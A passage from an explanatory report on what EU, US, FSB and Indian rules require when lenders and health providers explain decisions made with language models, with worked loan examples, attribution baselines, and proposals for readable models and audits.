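| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8), from 20 November 2026 | Yes | Yes | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing |
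| AI Act, Article 86, probably from 2 December 2027 | Where other EU law leaves a gap | Where other EU law leaves a gap | The model's role and the main elements of the decision |

If the lender refuses our applicant in October 2026 after an officer has read the summary, she may therefore have no right to an explanation under any of the three. She can still use the GDPR's general right of access to her personal data, which applies whether or not a decision is automated. That right should cover the summary, since it is about her, and she could then compare the summary with her file.

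### Patients and medical devices

Annex III covers only a few uses in healthcare. It includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services, systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, and systems that sort emergency calls or triage emergency patients. People affected by these systems can rely on Article 86, subject to the same doubts about timing. The exemption for older systems lasts only until 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, including the hospitals they run.

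A model that suggests a diagnosis or a treatment is normally a medical device. If device law requires an outside body to assess the device, the AI Act classifies it as high-risk through Annex I, which lists product safety laws. The law firm Cooley gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for these rules, which require the system's output to be understandable to the hospital. But the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it does not extend to the patient.

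A triage tool may be both a medical device and an Annex III system. In that case, the Omnibus requires the developer to follow the assessment procedure for devices. The tool remains an Annex III system, so Article 86 should still apply to a patient it gave low priority. A program that only searches and summarises records may be neither a medical device nor an Annex III system, depending on its developer's intended use.

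The GDPR gives patients only a limited right to an explanation of a model's decision. A hospital may base a fully automated decision on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, so such decisions should be rare. When a doctor decides with a model's help, the patient would have to show that the model's output largely determined the result, as the score did in the SCHUFA case, to claim this right. National law may require the doctor to explain the medical reasons for the treatment, but not the model.

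In the chart summary example, the model described a patient's "moderate" heart valve narrowing as "severe". A patient in the EU could use the right of access to obtain the summary and the original scan report, and notice that they differ. If a doctor had relied on the word "severe" in choosing a treatment, none of the three laws would normally oblige the hospital to find out why the model wrote it.

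## What do the United States and financial supervisors require?

If our applicant had applied to an American lender, she would be entitled to reasons for a refusal, whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a language model made the decision. Under American credit law, the refusal gives her that right, whereas the European rights mostly depend on how much of the decision was automated. But the reasons can be very short, and most of what financial supervisors have written about language models isn't binding.

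### What a refusal letter must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets detailed rules for putting the Act into effect. Both are binding. A lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. This adverse action notice must either give specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score isn't enough, so saying that a model put her risk above the lender's limit wouldn't be enough either.

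The official commentary on this rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must give the true reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to credit. The commentary's example is the age of her car. In effect, the explanation must be faithful even if that makes it less plausible. If the house moves led to a refusal, the lender can't give a more sensible-sounding reason instead.

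The United States requires much less detail than Europe. A lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In our applicant's notice, the lender could list "late payments" and "income" without saying what income would have been high enough. The rules don't fix the number of reasons, but the CFPB considers listing more than four unlikely to help.

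These rules make self-explanations risky. In the credit experiment described earlier, GPT-4-turbo rarely named all the main factors behind another model's score. A lender that let a language model guess the reasons would often send notices listing the wrong factors. Mistaking whether a factor raised or lowered the score is less of a legal problem, because the notice doesn't have to state the direction.

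A language model will return an answer for an application with missing information, and the gap may itself make the model more likely to favor refusing credit. But if the lender has enough data to decide and then refuses, it can't give "incomplete application" as the reason, even if the gap led to the refusal. The lender would have to notice that information such as income is missing before running the model, and ask the applicant for it.

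A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four or five key factors behind the score. Under the commentary, these factors don't count as reasons for the refusal because they explain the score rather than the lender's decision, so the lender must still give its own reasons.

### Selecting the reasons means choosing a baseline

Under the commentary, a lender can pick the principal reasons from a credit scoring system in various ways. The commentary describes two, both of which assume a scorecard that awards points for each factor. The lender finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, which can be the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants.

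Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 100:

| | Payment history | Income | Length of residence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our applicant | 20 | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| Average of those who just passed | 45 | 35 | 22 | 102 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 55 | 25 | 125 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | **25** | 10 | 7 | 42 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 25 | **30** | 10 | 65 |

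The main reason is payment history under the first method and income under the second. The lender may use either.

This choice of baseline also affects attribution scores. On a scorecard, a factor adds the same number of points whatever the other factors are, so the order in which we add factors doesn't change its contribution. Each shortfall is therefore the factor's Shapley value, averaged over the comparison group, with the sign reversed.

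A language model doesn't assign points to each factor, so a lender can't apply either method directly. The commentary also allows any other method that produces substantially similar results, but similarity is hard to show without results from either original method to compare against. The nearest equivalent is probably to average Shapley values over the same comparison groups.

We can try this on the loan table, where the lender approves anyone with a probability of refusal of 0.50 or less. The approved applicants exactly at that limit all have two late payments and earn 3,500 euros. Our applicant falls short of them only on income, which scores 0.30, while late payments score zero. If we instead compare her with all applicants, assuming the eight possible files are equally common, late payments score 0.196, income 0.133 and house moves 0.008.

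The first comparison would produce a notice that gives income as the only reason. Yet the lender would have approved her without the late payments, and the commentary also forbids leaving out any principal reason. So a lender could copy an accepted method as closely as possible and still send a misleading notice. Such a complete omission is less likely with real groups of borderline applicants, which are more varied than this one. Running the model once without the late payments would reveal the omission.

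### When a person and a model both take part

Suppose a lender automatically refuses anyone whose probability of refusal is above 0.70, approves anyone below 0.40 and sends the rest, the grey band, to a loan officer. Under the commentary, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. Our applicant, at 0.80, must therefore get reasons from the model. If the officer refuses an applicant at 0.55, the notice must draw on both the model's factors and the officer's, preferably with no more than four reasons in total.

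The rules are less clear when the model only writes a summary. If the officer makes the decision, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the officer reviewed, but the commentary doesn't mention summaries. If the summary turned two slightly late payments into "a history of missed payments", as in our earlier example, an officer who read nothing else could honestly give that as the reason. The notice would misdescribe the applicant even though it accurately described what the officer considered. She could dispute the reason, since she knows when she paid.

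### The withdrawn circulars

In 2022, the CFPB's Circular 2022-03 confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. The bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) dealt with lenders that use artificial intelligence and pick their reasons from its sample forms. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with more than 50 other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

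The withdrawal didn't change the duty, because the circulars only interpreted an Act and a regulation that remain in force. Neither the rule on specific reasons nor its commentary contains an exception for models that are hard to explain. But lenders and applicants lost an explicit answer to the argument that a model is too complex for specific reasons. The withdrawal might also mean that the bureau will enforce the rule less actively against lenders that use such models, but this is a guess, because the list gives no reason for withdrawing these two circulars.

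Lenders have to follow state law too. Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Bank supervisors leave generative AI out

Regulation B protects the applicant, whereas bank supervisors want to know whether the bank understands and controls its models. Their main guidance on this since 2011 had been SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

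The new guidance covers how banks develop, test, monitor and govern models, including models they buy. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies won't criticise a bank for not following it. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A bank therefore has supervisory guidance for an ordinary scoring model, whose workings are comparatively easy to explain, but none for a language model doing the same job. It may also be hard to tell which models count as generative AI, because the OCC bulletin doesn't define the term. A Llama model that writes "refuse" clearly counts, but a BERT model fine-tuned to return only a probability arguably doesn't, since producing a quantitative estimate is close to the guidance's own definition of a model.

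Suppose a bank scores applicants with XGBoost and uses a language model to turn the Shapley values into a refusal letter. The guidance covers the XGBoost model but not the language model, even though the language model's mistakes would appear in the letter the applicant reads. Regulation B applies to the letter in any case.

The agencies announced a request for information on model risk that would specifically consider banks' use of generative AI, which they didn't claim was low-risk. The request would only collect views, so it wouldn't create any duties by itself.

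### Medical advice and insurance denials

American medical device law contains something close to a test of explainability. Under a 2016 amendment, software that gives clinicians recommendations isn't a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that it doesn't analyse medical images. Another is that it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on how to apply the statute isn't binding.

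The legal condition concerns what the clinician can review, which may not be what produced the output. An assistant like CORA, which cites guidelines and case reports, gives a doctor something to check even if it would have given the same answer without those sources. But in the CORA trial, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. Software could therefore meet this condition and still lead doctors into errors.

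From January 2025, federal certification rules for health-record software required developers to show users standard information about the predictive models they supplied, such as what data the models were trained on and how they performed in validation. This information describes a model in general and can't explain its output for one patient. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the requirement, so hospitals may not be able to keep relying on it.

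Binding federal rules require employer health plans that deny a claim to give the specific reasons and the plan terms behind them. If the plan decides that a treatment isn't medically necessary, the patient can also get a free explanation of the clinical judgement that applies the plan's terms to her circumstances. This explanation has to go further than a reason such as "length of residence" in a credit notice. A ranking of the words that most influenced a language model wouldn't connect the patient's facts with the plan's terms. A fluent justification that a model wrote afterwards might appear to, so the plan would have to check that it gives the actual grounds for the denial.

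### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its final practices for adopting AI on 15 October 2026. The consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), appeared in June and describes the 12 practices as a menu for financial institutions. The practices aren't meant to set an international standard, and the FSB's decisions aren't binding.

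The eighth practice is for institutions to adopt more explainable AI where appropriate and feasible, or to consider compensating controls. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, indicates that the final version keeps this advice.

Under the draft, how explainable a model needs to be depends on its use. A bank might accept a less explainable model for fraud detection because it catches more fraud, whereas a model it relies on heavily for credit decisions may need to be more explainable. If an institution can't explain a model well enough, controls include narrowing its permitted uses, comparing it with a rival model, stress testing, more validation and closer human review. If too much risk remains, the institution considers a more explainable system, even one that performs worse.

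The FSB says institutions should recognise that the results of post-hoc explanations can depend on assumptions and on correlations between features, and shouldn't rely on a single method. It suggests "triangulation", which means combining two or more methods. This can expose a fault in one of them, but not an error they share. For example, if a lender compares our applicant with someone who also has two late payments, SHAP and integrated gradients will both give the late payments zero, and their agreement will make it look as if the late payments didn't affect the decision.

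For AI agents, the draft recommends tracing the intermediate steps as well as explaining the final output, for instance by keeping logs. A log could show that an agent drafting a credit memo opened a manager's email in favour of the loan, even if the agent's written reasoning never mentions it. To measure how much the email affected the memo, which the log can't show, the bank would have to run the agent again without the email.

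The final version is stricter about agents than the draft. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB also dropped the idea of treating AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that agents' capabilities can change when they get new tools or prompts. An explanation computed before such a change may no longer describe the system in use.

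Supervisors also want their own tools. In Project Noor, the Bank for International Settlements is working with authorities in Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia on a prototype that would show supervisors which factors influenced a model's decision and how much the decision would change if those factors changed. Of the two, the sensitivity results would be more useful for testing a bank's explanation of a refusal.

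### India's draft on model risk

In June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) proposed a more demanding text, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), and invited comments until 24 July. The RBI labels the draft as guidance and mostly states what institutions "should" do, although Reuters' *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026) described it as rules requiring banks to act.

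Its scope is much wider than the American guidance's. It would apply to banks, other lenders and credit information companies, and would cover generative AI. Even a spreadsheet would count as a model if a lender used it to set loan rates, whereas the American agencies exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

| Text | Status | Does it cover language models? | If the lender can't fully explain the model |
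|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Binding | Yes, whenever a lender refuses credit | The lender must still give accurate, specific reasons |
| US model risk guidance | Guidance, not enforceable | Not generative ones | No guidance |
| FSB practices | Voluntary | Yes | Compensating controls, or a more explainable system |
| RBI principles | Draft of June 2026 | Yes | Extra validation, checks on outputs and limits on use |

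Under the draft, each institution would set its own thresholds for explainability, and these would be higher for models that drive important decisions or strongly affect customers. The RBI defines explainability as a model's ability to express the important factors behind its results in an understandable way, but it gives no numerical thresholds and doesn't say how to measure explainability. A bank could meet a low threshold with a readable chart of SHAP scores, and the definition doesn't require it to test whether the chart is faithful to the model.

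The requirements for models that aren't fully explainable are more concrete, and include ways to verify and corroborate a model's outputs before anyone uses them. For a summary of a loan file, staff could check each statement against its source without knowing how the model produced it. The draft would also require institutions to guard against excessive variation in outputs for similar inputs. This requirement needs some interpretation, because any lender with a fixed limit will treat two nearly identical applicants differently if they fall on opposite sides of it.

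The draft also covers access to hosted models, which limits what a lender can explain. Under the draft, contracts with model suppliers should give the lender enough technical documentation to validate the model, and give the lender and its supervisor audit rights. If a supplier won't disclose enough, the lender should reduce the risk in other ways, such as restricting how it uses the model. A lender that can only send queries to a hosted model could find it hard to meet these standards for credit decisions.

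Lenders would also have to keep retired models in their inventory, with documentation, for at least ten years. That would help an applicant who disputes an old refusal, but the lender couldn't reproduce the decision from documentation alone. If a supplier hosts the model, only the supplier can keep a working copy.

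## What should regulators and users ask for when the model stays complex?

A lender can give every explanation the law requires and still leave our applicant unable to tell whether the refusal was right. Researchers, supervisors and consumer groups have proposed several remedies. The most radical is to stop using complex models for such decisions.

### A readable model for the decision itself

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should come from models people can read, such as scorecards and short rule lists. Rudin reasons that an explanation can't match a complex model in every case, because one that did could replace the model. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, the reader can't know whether a given case is among the other 10%.

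This argument is strong against surrogate rules but weaker against counterfactuals that the lender has tested on the model. "Without the two late payments, we would have approved you" can be exactly true of the model even though it covers only one case. Rudin objects that counterfactuals don't help people take account of facts outside the data. Suppose our applicant brings a new job contract. With a scorecard, the loan officer can see how many points income earns and judge how far the contract should raise the total. An officer using a language model could add the contract to the prompt, but would have to trust the resulting decision.

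Models with fewer inputs are also less prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, uses more than 130 factors. If each had a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms would contain at least one. Rudin reports that three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

The dispute is mostly about whether readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, though her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes and late payments. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), combinations of decision trees beat simple credit models by enough that institutions won't give them up. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the complex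 model had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per feature, so it correctly ranked 17 more of every thousand pairs of one positive and one negative case. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which readable models also lost only a little accuracy.

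No general result can settle whether a particular lender needs a complex model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks, which include loan approval. A lender that gets poor results from one readable method therefore hasn't shown that it needs a complex model. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) went further than trying one method. It used SHAP to find a complex model's most important features, then trained readable models on those, and could drop more than 80% of the features without losing accuracy.

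As a compromise, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) keeps an ordinary scorecard and adds a complex correction as a separate term, so a lender can report how much of each applicant's score came from the correction.

Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder one would make organisations report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Under either rule, the developer pays for the extra analysis and computing, and suppliers that charge for each prediction could lose business. An organisation that bought its model can still follow the milder rule, because the comparison needs only the model's predictions on past cases. But a lender could build a careless scorecard and present its poor results as proof that it needs the complex model. A supervisor could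 make this harder by letting outside researchers try to build a better scorecard on the same data.

### Letting the language model read and a scorecard decide

Reading the documents and making the decision are separate tasks. A language model can extract the facts from bank statements or medical notes, and a readable model can decide from those facts. Leonelli objects that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree, which is true if the input is the documents themselves.

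Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) tested this design with Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*. The model wrote ten yes-or-no questions, answered them for each case and revised them over 15 rounds based on the errors. A logistic regression then used the answers to make the decision. On HELOC, a set of home-equity credit records, the regression was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 50.7% when Haiku decided directly. In its direct decisions, Haiku labelled 81% of the applicants as risky, although only half were. On news topics, which have self-explanatory category names, Haiku was more accurate on its own (89.7% against 81.3%).

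The credit comparison favoured the regression, which learned from 400 labelled cases, while Haiku had no examples when it decided directly. The credit records were also already numbers, so ordinary software could have checked whether a debt ratio was above 40. The experiment shows that a language model can propose useful rules, but it is little evidence of how well the model extracts facts from messy documents. Butler and colleagues say developers need to validate the extraction separately.

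Someone also has to edit the questions. One of Haiku's questions refers to "recent illegal-trade activity", which presumably means a late payment rather than a crime.

In our loan case, the language model would enter two late payments, an income of 2,100 euros and two house moves on a form. The invented American scorecard would give the applicant 60 of the 100 points she needs. She could dispute any entry on the form or the number of points given for it. If the model gets each of ten entries right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, 18% of forms will contain at least one mistake. The lender should therefore show applicants the form before deciding.

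The design works particularly well for models bought from a supplier, because the lender can check the form against the documents and switch suppliers without changing how it decides. The lender does have to pay for those checks. An entry such as "stable employment: no" could still contain a hidden judgement, and the model might fill it in differently for two people with the same work history. A validator can test for this by changing only the applicant's name and checking whether the entry changes.

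In healthcare, a language model can build a tool that staff then use without the model. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), for example, describes agents that build a checklist in which every item has the same weight.

Leonelli proposes a more elaborate version in which a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, makes the decision. If the extracted facts contradict one another, the network sends them back to the language model to recheck. The design is conceptual and has no test results, and Leonelli considers turning text into variables an unsolved problem.

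### Reasons under the lender's own rules

A scorecard shows how the lender decided, but not whether it was entitled to decide that way. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that applicants should also get a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument connecting them. He points out that we don't expect judges to report which of their neurons fired, and that a judge who relies on an expert must still give reasons for the judgment. He also cites research in which people used to legal arguments didn't know how to interpret passages highlighted by attribution tools.

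For example, the lender might cite a rule in its credit policy that repayments may not exceed a third of income, and show the calculation. Our applicant could check the figures and dispute how the rule applies to her. If the policy doesn't mention house moves, the lender would struggle to justify counting them.

However, a valid justification can hide the real reason. Suppose the policy allows the lender to refuse anyone with two late payments. Of 100 such applicants, the model refuses the 40 who have moved recently and approves the 60 who haven't. The lender can correctly cite the late payments and the rule in all 40 refusal letters. Only a comparison with the other 60 applicants shows that the model refused these 40 because they had moved. Applicants therefore need a faithful explanation as well as a justification, and despite his title, Górski wants the right to an explanation to include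 both.

The lender bears the cost, which is mostly staff time. It can justify decisions this way even if it bought the model, because the justification comes from its own policy and the applicant's file. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications under a layer of logical rules, but he leaves this to future research. A lender that tries it should also ask the model to justify approving the same file. If both drafts are equally convincing, the rules didn't determine the outcome. It also helps to keep the steps apart, as in *CredWise* (2026), a research prototype that stores the prediction, its explanation and the relevant lending policy separately and leaves the decision to a person.

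### Less explanation in return for other safeguards

Some supervisors worry that strict explainability rules would keep useful models out of finance. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, suggests a waiver. A bank or insurer could use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and the shortfall is limited. The paper gives only its authors' views.

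In return, the firm would need safeguards such as human oversight and frequent stability tests, some of them run by third parties. Circuit breakers would stop the model automatically in extreme situations. Supervisors could allow such models to calculate a bank's minimum capital only for certain types of exposure, or set a higher floor on the result.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest that developers should have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones. This is close to Rudin's milder rule, so the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both would allow a complex model that is clearly better, but Rudin says she has yet to find a high-stakes task that needs one.

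The waiver depends on measuring how far a model falls short, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say current methods lack accepted measures of an explanation's correctness, so a supervisor would have to use judgement. A language model that decides on loans would probably not qualify, since it is hard to explain and there is little evidence that it beats a good scoring model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest that firms may have to limit language models to low-risk activities because they don't know how the suppliers trained the models.

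These safeguards protect the bank better than the applicant. A model that returns 0.80 on every run passes a repeatability test even if the late payments in the file belong to someone else, and a circuit breaker won't react to one wrong refusal. The firm pays for the tests, but applicants are also worse off because they get weaker reasons. The firm could still hide a weakness by choosing test conditions that don't reveal it.

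A firm that buys a model may not know enough about it to judge the risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which half of the UK financial firms that responded only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Supervisors disagree about what firms should do in this situation. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Taken literally, that would probably rule out every hosted language model. The American guidance of 2011, now replaced, instead let banks rely more on benchmarking and on testing how a bought model's outputs respond to changed inputs.

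### What BEUC wants for applicants

BEUC, which represents more than 40 consumer organisations in over 30 European countries, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation under the AI Act should let people recognise when their rights have been violated. BEUC says the explanation should cover the system's purpose, the types of personal data and the specific data used, any other inputs, and how these led to the outcome.

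BEUC wants EU guidelines to make deployers explain significant decisions without being asked. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation would have to give its reasons within a short, fixed time. If the explanation suggests a breach of the Act, the consumer could complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it.

Explaining every refusal seems practical. American lenders already have to give or offer reasons for each one, and changing each fact once in a 20-fact file takes only 20 more model calls. The lender would bear the cost. But guidelines may not be enough to impose this duty, because Article 86 gives people a right to "obtain" an explanation, which suggests they have to ask. BEUC says the EU should consider new legislation if guidelines prove insufficient.

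BEUC also expects explanations to help people detect biased data, poor validation or a lack of human oversight. An explanation of one refusal is unlikely to do this. Our applicant might learn that her house moves made no difference to her result, but not that the lender trained its model on files from biased loan officers. To find that out, she would need evidence from many cases, such as refusal rates and validation reports.

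A lender could meet BEUC's list and still mention only the counterfactuals that suit it. A lender that bought its model can report its own prompt, the output and the results of further queries, but it needs the supplier's help to say anything about the original training data.

### Evidence about the explanation, and access for auditors

Regulators could also require lenders to show that their explanations are reliable. Evidence could include how much an explanation changes when the lender computes it again, its fidelity to the model on refusals, and how often it beats random explanations of the same size. No single figure is enough, because a lender that always cites "credit history" would have perfectly stable explanations even when credit history did not drive the decision.

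The sample has to be large enough too. Our earlier rule list had 60% fidelity on 150 refusals, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Reducing the margin to three points would take roughly 1,000 refusals. Comparing one explanation with 50 random ones takes about 52 model calls, so testing 200 refusals would take about 10,400. Most lenders can afford this, but some hosted models don't return the probabilities the test needs.

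Auditors should also ask for the explanation software to be tested on a model whose behaviour is known. While developing the software for *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the researchers found that reading the wrong entry in LIME's output reversed every explanation. They now run LIME on a model whose output always rises with one feature and check that the feature's coefficient is positive. Without such a check, a lender could tell applicants that a higher income had counted against them when it had helped.

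If a language model writes the reasons, a validator can check each claim against the attribution scores the model received, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* does for credit decisions. This can catch invented reasons, but not errors in the scores.

Firms can choose favourable test settings, so the auditor should choose the files, the prompts and the method of removing text. The auditor can run all the tests above using only queries, provided the queries go to the exact model version the lender uses. The auditor can check the version by rerunning stored prompts from real decisions and comparing the results with the recorded outputs.

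Other tests require access to the model's weights and sometimes its training data. Górski mentions that the AI Act lets market surveillance authorities see source code. For a language model, source code alone would reveal little, because what the model learned is in its weights.

Suppliers will resist handing over weights, but an auditor could run tests on the supplier's own machines without taking a copy. A small lender has little power to insist on this access. A regulator could demand it once on behalf of every lender that uses the model, which would also spread the cost. Even then, the supplier may not have kept the training records required for the most accurate tracing methods.

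### One refusal, three sets of questions

Suppose our applicant suspects the lender refused her because she had moved house twice. The lender uses a hosted model, which the supplier fine-tuned on the lender's 5,000 old files. The lender has stored her prompt and the resulting refusal probability of 0.80.

| Who asks | Question | Tool | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Would you have approved me if I had not moved? | Rerun her file without the moves, then with other facts changed | How the lender treats other people who move |
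| Bank's validator | How many refusals depend on house moves, and where did the model learn this? | Reruns on many files, a rule list, and retraining without suspect batches | Whether the pattern came from the supplier's general training text |
| Supervisor | Do the refusal letters give the real reasons, and are the refusals justified? | Reruns on letters the supervisor picks, and a comparison with a readable model | Whether the refused applicants would have repaid |

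One query is enough to show the applicant that the moves didn't decide her case. She should also ask which changes would have got her the loan. If the lender sends a ranking of factors instead, she needs to know the baseline, because the leading factor can change with the comparison group, as it also did in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026).

Suppose the validator finds, as in our earlier test, that removing the moves turns 120 of 1,000 refusals into approvals. A rule list fitted to the model's decisions might show that most of these 120 applicants have low incomes and no late payments, which the validator can check on invented files. Retraining without suspect batches of training data, as described earlier, can help find the source of the pattern.

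The lender can act without knowing the source. It can delete the house moves from every prompt, then check that the model isn't inferring them from other details, such as several addresses on a bank statement.

The supervisor picks 200 refusal letters and reruns each file with all the stated reasons replaced by more favourable facts. If the model still refuses 12 of the applicants, something their letters left out was enough for a refusal. The supervisor should also change each fact that a letter doesn't mention. A letter to our applicant that cited only her late payments would pass the first check but fail this one, because a higher income would also have got her the loan.

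It is much harder to establish whether the refusals were justified, because the lender can see which approved customers repaid but not whether the people it refused would have. It could approve a small random sample of applicants who narrowly failed and see how many default. Some of these loans would go bad, and the default rate for the group wouldn't prove that our applicant would have repaid.
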